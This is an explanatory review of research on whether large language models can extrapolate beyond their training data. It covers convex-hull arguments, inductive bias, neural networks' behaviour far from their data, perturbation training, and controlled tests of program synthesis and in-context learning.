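# Whether large language models can extrapolate beyond their training data, and whether what they produce there is any good

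## What it means for a language model to go beyond its training data

A large language model is a computer program that developers fit to a very large body of writing. It produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to answer questions, write software and look for mathematical proofs, and much of the resulting text matches no passage in the training data. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that a model can only rearrange the writing it learned from or that it also learns rules that apply to cases outside it. The dispute matters in practice because some of the most valuable things people could ask for, such as a new drug or a new theorem, are absent from existing text.

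Prompts differ in how far they take a language model beyond its training data. The boiling point of ethanol, about 78 °C, appears in many documents. An explanation of that figure in rhyming couplets addressed to a ship's cook probably appears in none, though the chemistry, the couplets and the cook are all familiar. If a model is asked for a compound that superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure, it will write a formula just as fluently, but nobody knows a right answer. Any reader can judge the couplets, but the formula would have to be tested in a laboratory.

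Whether a model can produce something new and whether the new thing is any good are separate questions. Here, novelty means difference from a stated reference set, such as the training text or the published literature. Quality means correctness, usefulness or merit by a stated standard, and yield means the share of attempts that pass a stated test of quality.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that came next in the training text receive higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model.

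The software generates text by sampling, which means picking a token at random according to the probabilities, appending it, and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12% at temperature 1, 98% and 2% at 0.5, and 73% and 27% at 2. No positive temperature brings a probability to exactly zero, so unless the software cuts off the unlikely tokens (it often does), every possible string has some chance of appearing. In this thin sense a model can always leave its training text, as can a generator of random letters.

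Most models in use have had further training, often by reinforcement learning. In this process, the model's outputs are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or a test suite that determines whether an output is correct. For other tasks, developers use a proxy score, a measurable or learned substitute for the quality they want. A common proxy is the score given by a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning also makes the term "training data" less clear, because the model learns from its own scored attempts as well as from what people wrote.

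### Rival tests for being outside the data

One can treat training examples as draws from a training distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible texts. Interpolation is then prediction or generation within the region that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction or generation outside it. The distinction depends on how one defines that region, and researchers have used at least half a dozen tests.

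The oldest definition is geometric. If each training example is a point in space, the convex hull is the smallest convex region containing all the points. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, and a point outside it counts as extrapolation. Applying this test to text requires turning the text into points, and there are many ways to do that.

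Another test is whether a text lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of texts with nonzero probability. For language, the result depends heavily on how the distribution is defined. If it consists only of the documents in the corpus, every sentence that is not a copy lies outside, but if it is the process by which people write, nearly everything a person might write lies inside. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. It considers all models of some class that fit the training support perfectly, and measures how badly any of them can do on a sequence at most δ away from that support. This "extrapolation uncertainty" is zero at δ = 0 and grows with δ. The definition is clear, but applying it still requires a measure of distance between texts.

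The most common term, "out-of-distribution", usually covers both texts that are impossible under the training distribution and texts that are only unlikely. But any particular page of prose is extremely unlikely, and rarity doesn't reliably predict difficulty. For example, a string of forty random digits is easy to copy even though it has almost certainly never appeared before.

Researchers can also measure how far a new text is from its nearest training example in a learned representation. A network converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar uses get similar lists. This distance comes closer to the everyday idea of being unlike anything seen before. But it depends on how the network was trained, and two puzzles with nearly the same wording but different solutions may get similar lists.

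Searching the corpus for an exact sequence of words is simpler, if the corpus is open. But new wording is easy to produce, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens and a large corpus holds perhaps 10^13 tokens. A paraphrase of a known idea therefore passes as new (a later section covers better measures of originality). The last test, whether a fact postdates the training cutoff, clearly identifies what a model cannot have read, but a model may be able to work out some of those facts. It could calculate the times of next year's eclipses from astronomy already in print, but nothing in print determines the result of next year's election.

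It also matters whether the input or the output is supposed to lie outside the training data. The superconductor request is an input that surely appears in the training data many times, but the right output for it does not appear there.

### The convex-hull argument

Of these tests, the convex hull has the most developed mathematics. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that with realistic amounts of data, almost no new input lies inside the hull. This undermines the popular belief that models do well inside the hull and badly outside it.

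In one dimension, the hull of n numbers is the interval from the smallest to the largest. If those numbers and one new number come independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the smallest, so the new one is the smallest with probability 1/(n + 1). It is the largest with the same probability, so it falls outside the hull with probability 2/(n + 1). This chance falls quickly as the data grow, from one in 50 with 99 earlier draws to one in 500 with 999.

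In a plane, a point can lie within the data's horizontal and vertical ranges and still be outside the convex hull, near a corner of the rectangle those ranges form. A point is outside the hull exactly when it is further out than every training point in some direction. Adding dimensions adds directions in which this can happen.

If the training points and a new point each have d coordinates that are independent standard normal numbers (drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the new point typically lies about √d from the centre, because the squares of its coordinates add up. Along the line from the centre through the new point, each training point's position is a single standard normal number, usually between −2 and 2, however large d is. A weighted average of the training points cannot lie farther along this line than the farthest of them. The new point can therefore be such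 an average only if at least one training point reaches as far along the line as it does, which is about 10 when d is 100.

A standard normal number exceeds r with probability at most ½e^(−r²/2). Averaging this over the new point's possible distances r from the origin gives ½ × 2^(−d/2), so with n training points, the chance of landing in the hull is at most (n/2) × 2^(−d/2). To keep this bound from shrinking, n must double for every two dimensions added. With a trillion training points, the chance is below one in 2,000 for d = 100 and below one in a billion billion for d = 200.

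Balestriero and colleagues cite a similar theorem, which Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. If there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, the chance that a new point falls in their convex hull tends to zero as d grows.

The amount of data needed for interpolation depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data, even if the data lie on a curved surface (a manifold) of much lower dimension. Photographs perhaps lie on such a surface, since they have many thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether a low-dimensional manifold makes interpolation easier, using artificial data. The sample needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions when points lay along a one-dimensional curve that bends through all of them, but not when points lay in a flat four-dimensional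 slice of the space. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) illustrates why with a circle. A circle is one-dimensional, yet any new point on it lies outside the hull of the others, because the hull cuts straight across between neighbours.

Real images behaved the same way. Balestriero and colleagues passed photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, through a trained network and kept a random selection of the 512 numbers it computes for each picture. With a million training images, 90% of the test images fell inside the training hull when the researchers kept 10 numbers, 26% when they kept 20, and 1% when they kept 30.

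Nobody appears to have run the corresponding calculation on a frontier language model. But these models represent each token with thousands of numbers, and if even a couple of hundred of those vary fairly independently, people could not assemble a large enough corpus. Almost every realistic prompt is therefore probably extrapolation in the hull sense.

If so, correct answers lie outside the hull as well as wrong ones, and being outside is a sign of neither success nor failure. A property that nearly all inputs share cannot separate those a model handles well from those it handles badly, so citing the hull result as proof that models generalise everywhere misreads it. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) still uses the argument as a reason to care about extrapolation and to build methods for inputs outside the support.

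When data has fewer dimensions, whether a test point lies inside the hull helps somewhat to predict how well a model will handle it. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, trained three standard classifiers on 109 public data sets and compared test points inside and outside the hull, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. All three did modestly worse outside the hull. Logistic regression scored 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82. The paper also notes that a point just outside the hull but close to known examples may be easier to classify than one inside it where examples are sparse.

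Two later results explain part of the remaining disagreement. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied to the 2021 paper that most test points do lie inside the hull in a suitably chosen space. He added that hull membership was the wrong criterion, since measures of closeness to the training set tracked accuracy better. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) shows how much the choice of space matters. After compression to the directions that hold 99% of the variation, between 46% and 99.6% of test points lay inside the hull, depending on the data set. For one of those data sets, the share fell to 1.3% when the calculation used all 14 original features.

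The same paper then tested a plainer kind of extrapolation by withholding roughly the top tenth of one feature's values at a time. On all eight data sets, every method that relied on a single model did worse on this test than on ordinary random splits. So predictions can get worse farther from the data, if the distance is in a direction that matters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that most predictions are extrapolation by the hull test but close to interpolation along the curved surface where the data lie. That seems right, and it means we can't say whether models "only interpolate" until we specify the region within which a prediction counts as interpolation.

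### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that a language model cannot reliably perform a task that requires an output outside the convex hull of the training support, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode, or information more recent than the training data. They predict sudden collapse beyond this horizon. They also argue that larger models, more data and better prompts cannot help, and that a model using a physics simulator might cross the horizon but would no longer be a pure language model.

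The 2021 result shows that the hull condition fails as a test, because it would put nearly every task beyond the horizon, including the many that models perform well. Kimuya and colleagues place textbook uses of Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) inside the hull and their own test case outside it, but they computed neither position. They also don't specify coordinates in which anyone could check, and the compressed data sets show that the choice of coordinates can change whether a point falls inside the hull.

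Their experiment does contain a failure. The group already had laboratory measurements of a short circuit in a small circuit whose diodes limit the voltage. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write a program that would generate such data, once from the nominal voltages and currents alone and once with the full experimental procedure. At the 2.5-volt setting, the laboratory had recorded an average of 0.913 volts and 8.46 amperes. The program written without the procedure gave 2.50 volts and 50.0 amperes, and the one written with it gave 0.054 volts and 4.89 amperes. The second program's data also had a very irregular distribution, and voltage fell as current rose, which is wrong for a simple resistance. In a parallel run, the group asked the model for the numbers directly, and those were poor too.

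Kimuya and colleagues give the most weight to a different finding: in the generated data, resistance equalled voltage divided by current to within about 10^(−17) ohms, whereas the laboratory data showed discrepancies of several thousandths of an ohm. They read this as proof that the model treats a physical law as an algebraic identity and has no notion of independent, noisy measurements. But the prompt, which they print in an appendix, told the model to compute the resistance. An engineer or a program following that instruction would also divide voltage by current and get no discrepancy apart from rounding.

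Other parts of the comparison are also weak. The prompt for the first program never mentions diodes, so the program's failure to model them is no evidence about reasoning. The physical law used as the benchmark fits the laboratory's own measurements slightly worse than a flat line at the average voltage would. The study also tested only one model on one circuit, with no human working from the same instructions. It does show that a language model, given a written description of an unusual circuit, simulated it badly and missed the voltage by a factor of about 17. The cause could have been distance from the training data, an ambiguous description or an ordinary mistake in the program, and the study doesn't establish which. The group's conclusion is more cautious than their theory and limits the claim to the conditions they tested.

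The other two conditions are more substantial. A model cannot recall an event that happened after its training ended, although a prompt or a search can supply the fact, and some later events are predictable. Testing whether learned correlations can substitute for causal reasoning requires experiments that vary the causal structure and hold everything else fixed.

### Howard's view and the reply

Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai courses on deep learning and in 2018 helped develop one of the first methods for pretraining a language model and adapting it to new tasks, holds a more careful version of the pessimistic view. In a March 2026 podcast interview, Howard distinguished between creativity that combines things already known and creativity that moves outside the distribution. Howard thinks language models are good at the first kind, perhaps startlingly good, because they can combine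 nearly everything people have written. Howard thinks they can also produce something outside the distribution, but not do it well. Howard compared this to fitting a curve through points on a page, where the curve shoots off in an arbitrary direction after the last point.

Part of Howard's evidence comes from daily work in research and development, which stays near the edge of what others have done. Several times a day, Howard says, a model goes from brilliant to unable to grasp basic premises. A more telling example is a C compiler that Anthropic had its model Claude write in Rust, another programming language, without access to any compiler's source code. Howard regards the result as a translation of existing work, because the code of widely used compilers appears many times in the training data. Chris Lattner, who created the best known of them, had told Howard that the new program repeated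 a design choice that Lattner now considers a mistake and that no other compiler shares. Such a shared oddity is good evidence that this feature was derived from existing work, but it doesn't show how much of the rest of the program had a precedent. Howard also saw the solutions AI had found to mathematical problems by then as combinations of closely related human results. A later section covers what has happened in mathematics since.

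The objection to Howard is that nobody can test his general claim. If "inside the distribution" includes whatever one could reach by recombining all human writing, at any level of abstraction, it is hard to name anything that is certainly outside. One can always explain a failure by saying the model strayed beyond its data, and a success by saying the data covered the case, so the claim doesn't predict which will happen. The hull result also raises a problem for the picture of the curve. In high dimensions, nearly every input lies past the last data point in some direction, so if that alone made predictions wrong, models would fail almost everywhere. Something else must keep many predictions accurate, presumably the method's inductive bias (whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well).

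It is also hard to tell why a model failed. When a model does badly at spatial puzzles, the design of the network may be unsuited to the task, or the prompt may have left out something the user took for granted. The training text may also hold too few examples, which would make this a failure to extrapolate, or it may hold enough and the model may have learned the wrong pattern from them, which would make it a failure to interpolate. An outsider can hardly tell these last two apart when the corpus runs to trillions of tokens and the developer does not publish it.

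Despite this reply, Howard may be right that models falter on unfamiliar work, even if "outside the distribution" is a poor name for the reason. The same uncertainty makes an impressive answer weak evidence of extrapolation when the model's training data is secret. To get better evidence, an experimenter has to control the training data, as in the tests described two sections below, so that the distance between the question and the data is known before the model answers.

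## Why a pattern is easy to extend and the data do not say which extension is right

Suppose someone measures four points, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), and wants to predict y at x = 5. Almost everyone would say 10, because the line y = 2x passes through all four points. The curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) also passes through them, because at each measured x one of the brackets is zero, which makes the extra term zero. At x = 5 the extra term is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so the curve gives 34.

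Multiplying the extra term by any constant c leaves the fit perfect and changes the prediction at x = 5 to 10 + 24c, which can be any number. A fifth measurement of (5, 10) would rule out every curve of this kind except the line, but multiplying the extra term by (x − 5) gives a new curve that fits all five points and predicts 132 at x = 6, where the line predicts 12. Predictions between the points are no safer in principle. At x = 2.5 the original curve gives about 5.56 instead of 5, and increasing c would widen that gap without limit. The same problem arises when y is a quality score, as later sections discuss.

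In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about words. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first statement predicts that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

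Goodman pointed out that whether the definition of "grue" needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need the date to define "green", so mentioning a date doesn't by itself make "grue" more contrived. The same change of terms works for the curve. If u stands for y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4), the curve becomes u = 2x, and the equation for the ordinary line now needs the four brackets. Goodman proposed favouring words that people have often used in past predictions. That describes what people do, but it doesn't explain why predictions made with those words should come true.

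### Inductive bias

Many continuations fit the data equally well, so the prediction depends on the learning method's inductive bias. Three methods that all fit the four points perfectly give different answers at x = 5. A straight-line fit gives 10. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the closest known example, gives 8. A method that picks the fourth-degree polynomial with the smallest sum of squared coefficients gives about 10.5.

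If every continuation were equally likely, these methods would all do equally well on average. One method can do better than another only because some continuations are more common in the world and it happens to predict those.

### What neural networks do far from their data

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Layers of these units compute a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so the function must be straight beyond its last kink. That kink could be far outside the training data, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the function usually straightens out much sooner. They proved that, along any line outwards from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t at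 distance t. The proof covers two-layer networks of unlimited width, trained in very small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions just outside the training range.

These networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could continue linear functions reliably, but only if the training data covered every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues also showed that building the nonlinear part of a problem into the network can get round this limit. To find the shortest route through a graph, a standard algorithm repeatedly adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the edge connecting it, then takes the minimum. If the network's design already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Networks with a suitable design worked on graphs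 larger than any in their training data.

Three years later, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a constant close to the best answer a network could give if it ignored its input. For the four points, that constant would be the average y, which is 5, if error is measured by squared error. For a classifier, it is the share of each label in the training data. The drift appeared in eight data sets of images and text and with three measures of error, but not for some inputs, such as those deliberately altered to fool the network.

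The proposed explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with the features of the training examples. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those weights, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that these constants alone produce something close to the best single answer to give without looking at the input. Designers can use this to encourage a network to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. A blind guess among ten equally common classes then loses 3.5 points on average, so abstaining is the best policy that ignores the input, and the network tends to fall back on it.

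Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, have since shown that layer normalisation can stop a network's predictions from growing without limit as its inputs grow. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers in a layer so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Once an input is very large, doubling it hardly changes the rescaled numbers, so the output stops growing. They proved that, in infinitely wide networks, one such layer keeps the average prediction bounded whatever the training data, and that without one, the average prediction grows without limit for some training data.

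The bound can improve extrapolation. When Ziomek and colleagues predicted a structural property of proteins larger than any in the training data, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for a plain network, although the two did about equally well on proteins of familiar size. But if the true pattern is y = 2x, a prediction that levels off is wrong. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say what a good extrapolation is without further assumptions.

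### Why periodic functions are hard

A sine wave repeats every 2π, so a straight line cannot follow it. A sloping line's error grows without limit. The best flat line is zero, which misses every peak and trough and has a mean squared error of one half over whole periods. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) showed that a network's output outside the training range depends directly on its type of unit. The outputs of ReLU networks grew towards plus or minus infinity, while those of networks with tanh units, which flatten at both ends, settled towards a constant. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on three full periods of a sine wave, and it still failed to continue the wave.

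An obvious remedy is to build repetition into the network's units. One proposed unit, called "snake", computes x + sin²(ax), which can work if the designer already knows the frequency. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) found that training often drove the frequency in such networks as high as it could go, missing the right value.

Another remedy is to change how x is encoded. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) compared two encodings, a set of sine waves of different frequencies and a string of binary digits. In both, most of the features repeat when x moves by half the total range, so a network can output a shifted copy of what it learned in training. With 24 cycles, the copy lines up with the true wave, and both encodings worked. With about 22.6 cycles, the copy doesn't line up, and the sine encoding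 failed on all four wave shapes. The binary encoding continued all four, though unreliably for a triangle wave.

Such remedies can worsen extrapolation on other functions. In *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), a change of architecture cut the mean squared error on a sine wave outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 but raised the error on a tanh curve from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

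Liu and colleagues also tested combinations of periodic patterns. Each problem shows two repeating strings of digits, and the network has to add them position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. A small transformer trained on periods from 4 to 14 got 94.7% of digits right for familiar pairs of periods, but only 22.6% for periods outside that range. It did little better, at 29.8%, on pairs missing from the middle of the training range, which most people would call interpolation. Training on a narrower range, with denser coverage and a smaller gap in the middle, raised the score in the gap to 56.5% but left the score outside the range at 22.7%. Going from three layers to seven raised the score in the gap to 57.2% and the score outside to 32.7%.

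The paper attributes these failures to the architecture, but its mathematical argument covers only how a transformer encodes positions. The tests also did not let the model write out intermediate steps.

### The case for simple rules

People usually defend answering 10 by saying that the line is simpler than the curve. Goodman's example shows that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to write it. A sine wave takes only a few symbols in ordinary mathematics, but a ReLU network would need infinitely many straight pieces to match it. Even so, rules that are short in mathematical notation or computer code have a good record, partly because there are so few of them.

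A short rule that fits plenty of data probably doesn't fit by luck, because there are few short rules. Twenty binary digits can encode about a million different rules. If one of them is wrong in at least 10% of cases, the chance that it gets 200 independent examples right is at most 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. Even if all million rules were that bad, the chance that any of them would fit all 200 examples would be below one in 1,000. A hundred digits can encode about 10^30 rules, and for that many the same calculation doesn't show that a lucky fit is unlikely.

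This argument applies to new cases from the same source as the old ones. If all the data came from between 1 and 4, it does not cover x = 5 unless we also assume that the process behind the data works the same way outside that range. Often it does. The law of gravity that describes a falling apple also describes a comet, and addition works the same way for 40-digit numbers as for two-digit ones. In such cases the rule is short because it describes the process itself, so it also holds outside the range.

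The obvious rule can fail even in mathematics. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest number of regions the lines can make inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. The number seems to double each time, but six points give 31. The true formula is a fourth-degree polynomial, a more complicated rule that also fits the first five answers. In nature, a simple trend often holds only until a resource runs out. Bacteria in a dish double at a steady rate while food is plentiful, and measurements from those first hours may not show when the growth will stop.

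The simplest rule that fits the data may be one that nobody wanted. Xu and colleagues mention an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A network trained on it could learn to recognise sand instead of camels, and it would make no mistakes until someone showed it a camel in a field.

### Extrapolation uncertainty and perturbation training

The extrapolation uncertainty mentioned in the previous section measures how much freedom the data leave. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* defines it exactly by comparing pairs of models. Among all pairs in a class that give identical next-token probabilities on the training text, it is the largest disagreement on any text within δ of the training support:

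U(δ) = sup TV(P(· | x′), Q(· | x′)),

where P and Q are the two models, x′ is the text, and "sup" means the largest value over all the allowed choices. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If one model is certain that 10 comes next and the other is certain of 34, it equals 1.

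This definition of uncertainty does not depend on the right answer. Only one straight line fits the four points, so the class of straight lines has no uncertainty at x = 5, but the line's prediction would still be wrong if the true value were 34. Low uncertainty therefore means that the models make similar predictions, which may all be wrong.

To reduce the uncertainty, the paper's method inserts synonyms of randomly chosen tokens at random places in the text before each prediction, both in training and when the model generates text. An unfamiliar text altered slightly in this way may resemble a familiar one. The paper proves that the uncertainty falls to zero if every unfamiliar text within reach has the same distribution of altered versions as some text in the training support. But replacing every text with one fixed sentence would also meet this condition, and the resulting model would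 ignore its prompt.

The paper also gives a bound for a simpler scheme that replaces tokens at random. If β is the chance of replacing each token, models that agree on the training support differ by at most 2(1 − β) on a text one token away. Since the distance between them cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when β is above one half. The experiments on real text used a much lower value, 0.025, for the synonym method.

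Those experiments trained small models on Wikipedia articles and tested them on other kinds of text. The main metric was Mauve, which measures how closely a model's writing resembles human writing overall, with 1 as the best score. On general web text, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.57 for GPT-2 and from 0.44 to 0.56 for OPT-125M. The gains appeared only when the method altered text in both training and generation. One competing training method scored slightly higher for GPT-2, at 0.58.

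The successor paper, *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), replaced the random synonyms with small learned changes to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. For an OPT model, the new method cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, from 226 to 104 on web text and from 604 to 235 on German. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Performance fell on familiar material, with the Mauve score on Wikipedia text dropping from 0.77 to 0.62.

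The successor's results also weaken the case for the original method. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and test set, synonym insertion gave worse perplexity than plain training. On web text, its Mauve score was slightly higher than plain training's for OPT (0.34 against 0.33) and lower for the other two models. The learned version did better, but the gain may not come from extrapolation. A model that had seen only English Wikipedia could hardly predict German or computer code as well as these did, so they had probably already learned from much broader text. If so, the method may work partly by keeping the models from forgetting that earlier training.

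### Language models continuing functions

The essay *The Extrapolation Problem* argues that today's networks cannot extrapolate, and that more data only widen the region in which they interpolate. One commenter objected that a large enough network can approximate any function, including the right continuation. Others answered that the theorems behind this claim cover only a bounded region and apply to every possible function, so they give no way to pick the right one. A better objection from the same discussion is that pretraining can supply the inductive bias needed to choose, because a network that has learned which patterns are common in a field has some basis for continuing a new one.

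This is the main reason to expect more of language models than of the small networks above. Language models also receive a number like 10,000 as one or a few familiar tokens rather than as a position far along an axis, so the results about straight lines and constants don't apply to them directly.

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, tested how a language model extends functions to large inputs. They gave it two points with x between −5 and 5, told it whether the function was linear or Gaussian (a bell curve), and asked for the value at 40 inputs from 10 to 10,000, each in a separate prompt. For three Gaussian functions, the model answered close to zero, which is correct because a bell curve quickly approaches zero. For three linear functions, its answers broadly followed the line, so it was not giving the same default answer to every large input.

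But the prompt gave the type of curve, which is the hard part to work out. Two points determine a straight line, so extending it takes only arithmetic. A bell curve also needs a height, centre and width, which two points are too few to determine, but any bell curve of ordinary width centred near the data is practically zero at 10,000. The experiment shows that a model can apply a rule it is given far beyond the examples, but does not test whether the model can find the rule. The paper shows these results as plots without error figures, so they establish only that the model is roughly right.

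In other experiments in the paper, when the prompt did not name the type of function, the models' answers tended to follow a straight line or to rise or fall steadily. Naming the right type improved the predictions and naming a wrong one made them worse, so a phrase in the prompt acted much like an inductive bias. The models could not always describe the pattern in their own answers. In some trials the numbers rose in a nearly straight line, but the model called the trend "unclear".

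Lei and Cooper also used GPT-4o's predictions to guide a search for the best point of the Branin function, a formula long used to test optimisation methods. The prompt called it an unknown function. The search got closer to the optimum than one guided by a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method. The researchers then altered the function, moving its best points but keeping its general shape, and chose starting measurements that resembled those of the original. GPT-4o's advantage disappeared, probably because it was still relying on the familiar version. Its search on the altered function improved when the researchers added a warning that many functions could fit the data.

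## How far learned rules carry in controlled tests

In a controlled test, the experimenter generates the whole training set, leaving out one kind of case, and then tests the model on that kind. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) explain in *Beyond the Training Distribution* why ordinary programming benchmarks can't show how far a problem is from the training data. Some popular test problems have leaked into training corpora and inflated the scores. Newer benchmarks use problems published after a model's training ended, but without access to the training data, nobody can tell how much those problems differ from older ones.

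Controlled tests are less realistic. Training many models from scratch is practical only if they are small, and researchers usually need an artificial task to know everything in the training data. Such models also lack the broad pretraining that could help a larger model choose between continuations. A failure therefore shows only that one kind of model did not learn a rule from one training set. A success is more informative because it shows that a network can learn a rule that holds where it had no data.

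### Program synthesis

In the test by Voigt and colleagues, a model receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write a program that produces the right output for every input. The programs are formulas in one variable, built from the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, using at most six operations each. The researchers listed every such program, about 7 million after removing duplicates and unusable ones. They trained each model on a million programs and tested it on 1,000 others. The models were transformers with two to eight layers, small enough to train on one graphics card in a day or less.

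The study measures how far apart programs are in behaviour (semantic distance) and in structure (syntactic distance). For semantic distance, the researchers compute each program's outputs on a fixed grid of inputs, rescale them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, compress them to 32 numbers, and take the straight-line distance between the two programs' lists of numbers. For syntactic distance, they break each program's tree of operations into small fragments and compress the fragment counts to 32 numbers. The programs x × (x + x) and x × x + x × x both compute 2x², so their semantic distance is zero, but their structures differ. Because of the rescaling, x and x + x are also at semantic distance zero, although they are different functions.

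The first experiment changed how often each kind of program appeared in training (the density) but not which programs could appear (the support). One training set was spread evenly over behaviours, another evenly over structures, and a third, called diverse, covered both. The table gives the share of test programs that each model solved on its first try.

| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
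|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The paper's main result is that training on the diverse set instead of the semantic set raised the score from about 10% to about 19% on test programs from outside the semantic distribution. The fairest comparison is on the syntactic test, which matched neither training set, and there the score rose from 10.6% to 19.5%. However, the specialised model did much better than the diverse one on its own kind of program.

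The second experiment tested models outside the range of their training data. Voigt and colleagues drew a sphere around the centre of each 32-number space so that it held 80% of the programs. They trained models only on programs inside the sphere, then tested them both inside it, which counts here as interpolation, and outside it. Models solved 13.1% of problems whether the behaviour was familiar or not, but unfamiliar structure cut their score from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative fall of about 30%. Ten tries per problem raised both structure scores but left a similar relative gap, 41.6% against 30.5%.

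The paper calls this a severe struggle with extrapolation, which seems too strong, since the model still solved more than two-thirds as many problems outside the sphere as inside it. The programs outside may also be harder for other reasons, such as their length. Larger models did better everywhere, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power, and the gap for unfamiliar structures widened. When the test distribution differed from the training distribution, the problems that models solved were on average closer to a training example than those they failed. Unlike current programming models, none of these models could write out intermediate steps.

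### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?* (Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extends to tasks missing from training, using the equation z = ax + by. Each prompt gave several sets of values for x, y and z that shared the same hidden coefficients a and b, and the model had to find z for a new x and y. For example, if a is 2 and b is 1, then x = 10 and y = 3 give z = 23.

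The group fine-tuned ByT5, a pretrained model with 580 million parameters, on such prompts. They replaced every digit with an arbitrary symbol so that the model could not use arithmetic from pretraining. The coefficients ran from 0 to 9, and a was always 5 in the test. With four examples in the prompt, a model trained on all 100 pairs of coefficients got 97.9% right. A model trained with 5 as a value of b but never of a got 82.5%. When 5 was never a coefficient in training, accuracy was 6.6%.

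The paper calls the last case extrapolation, although by numerical range it is interpolation, since 5 lies between 4 and 6. A model that had learned multiplication as a general procedure would have handled this case. This one seems to have learned a separate routine for each coefficient, which it could transfer from b to a, but it could not form one for a new coefficient.

A simple classifier could still identify the pair of coefficients from the failing model's internal numbers with 99.3% accuracy. Shinto and colleagues conclude that the model recognised the new task but failed to produce the right output. But they had trained the classifier on labelled examples of all 100 pairs, so the result shows only that the model represents prompts for different pairs differently.

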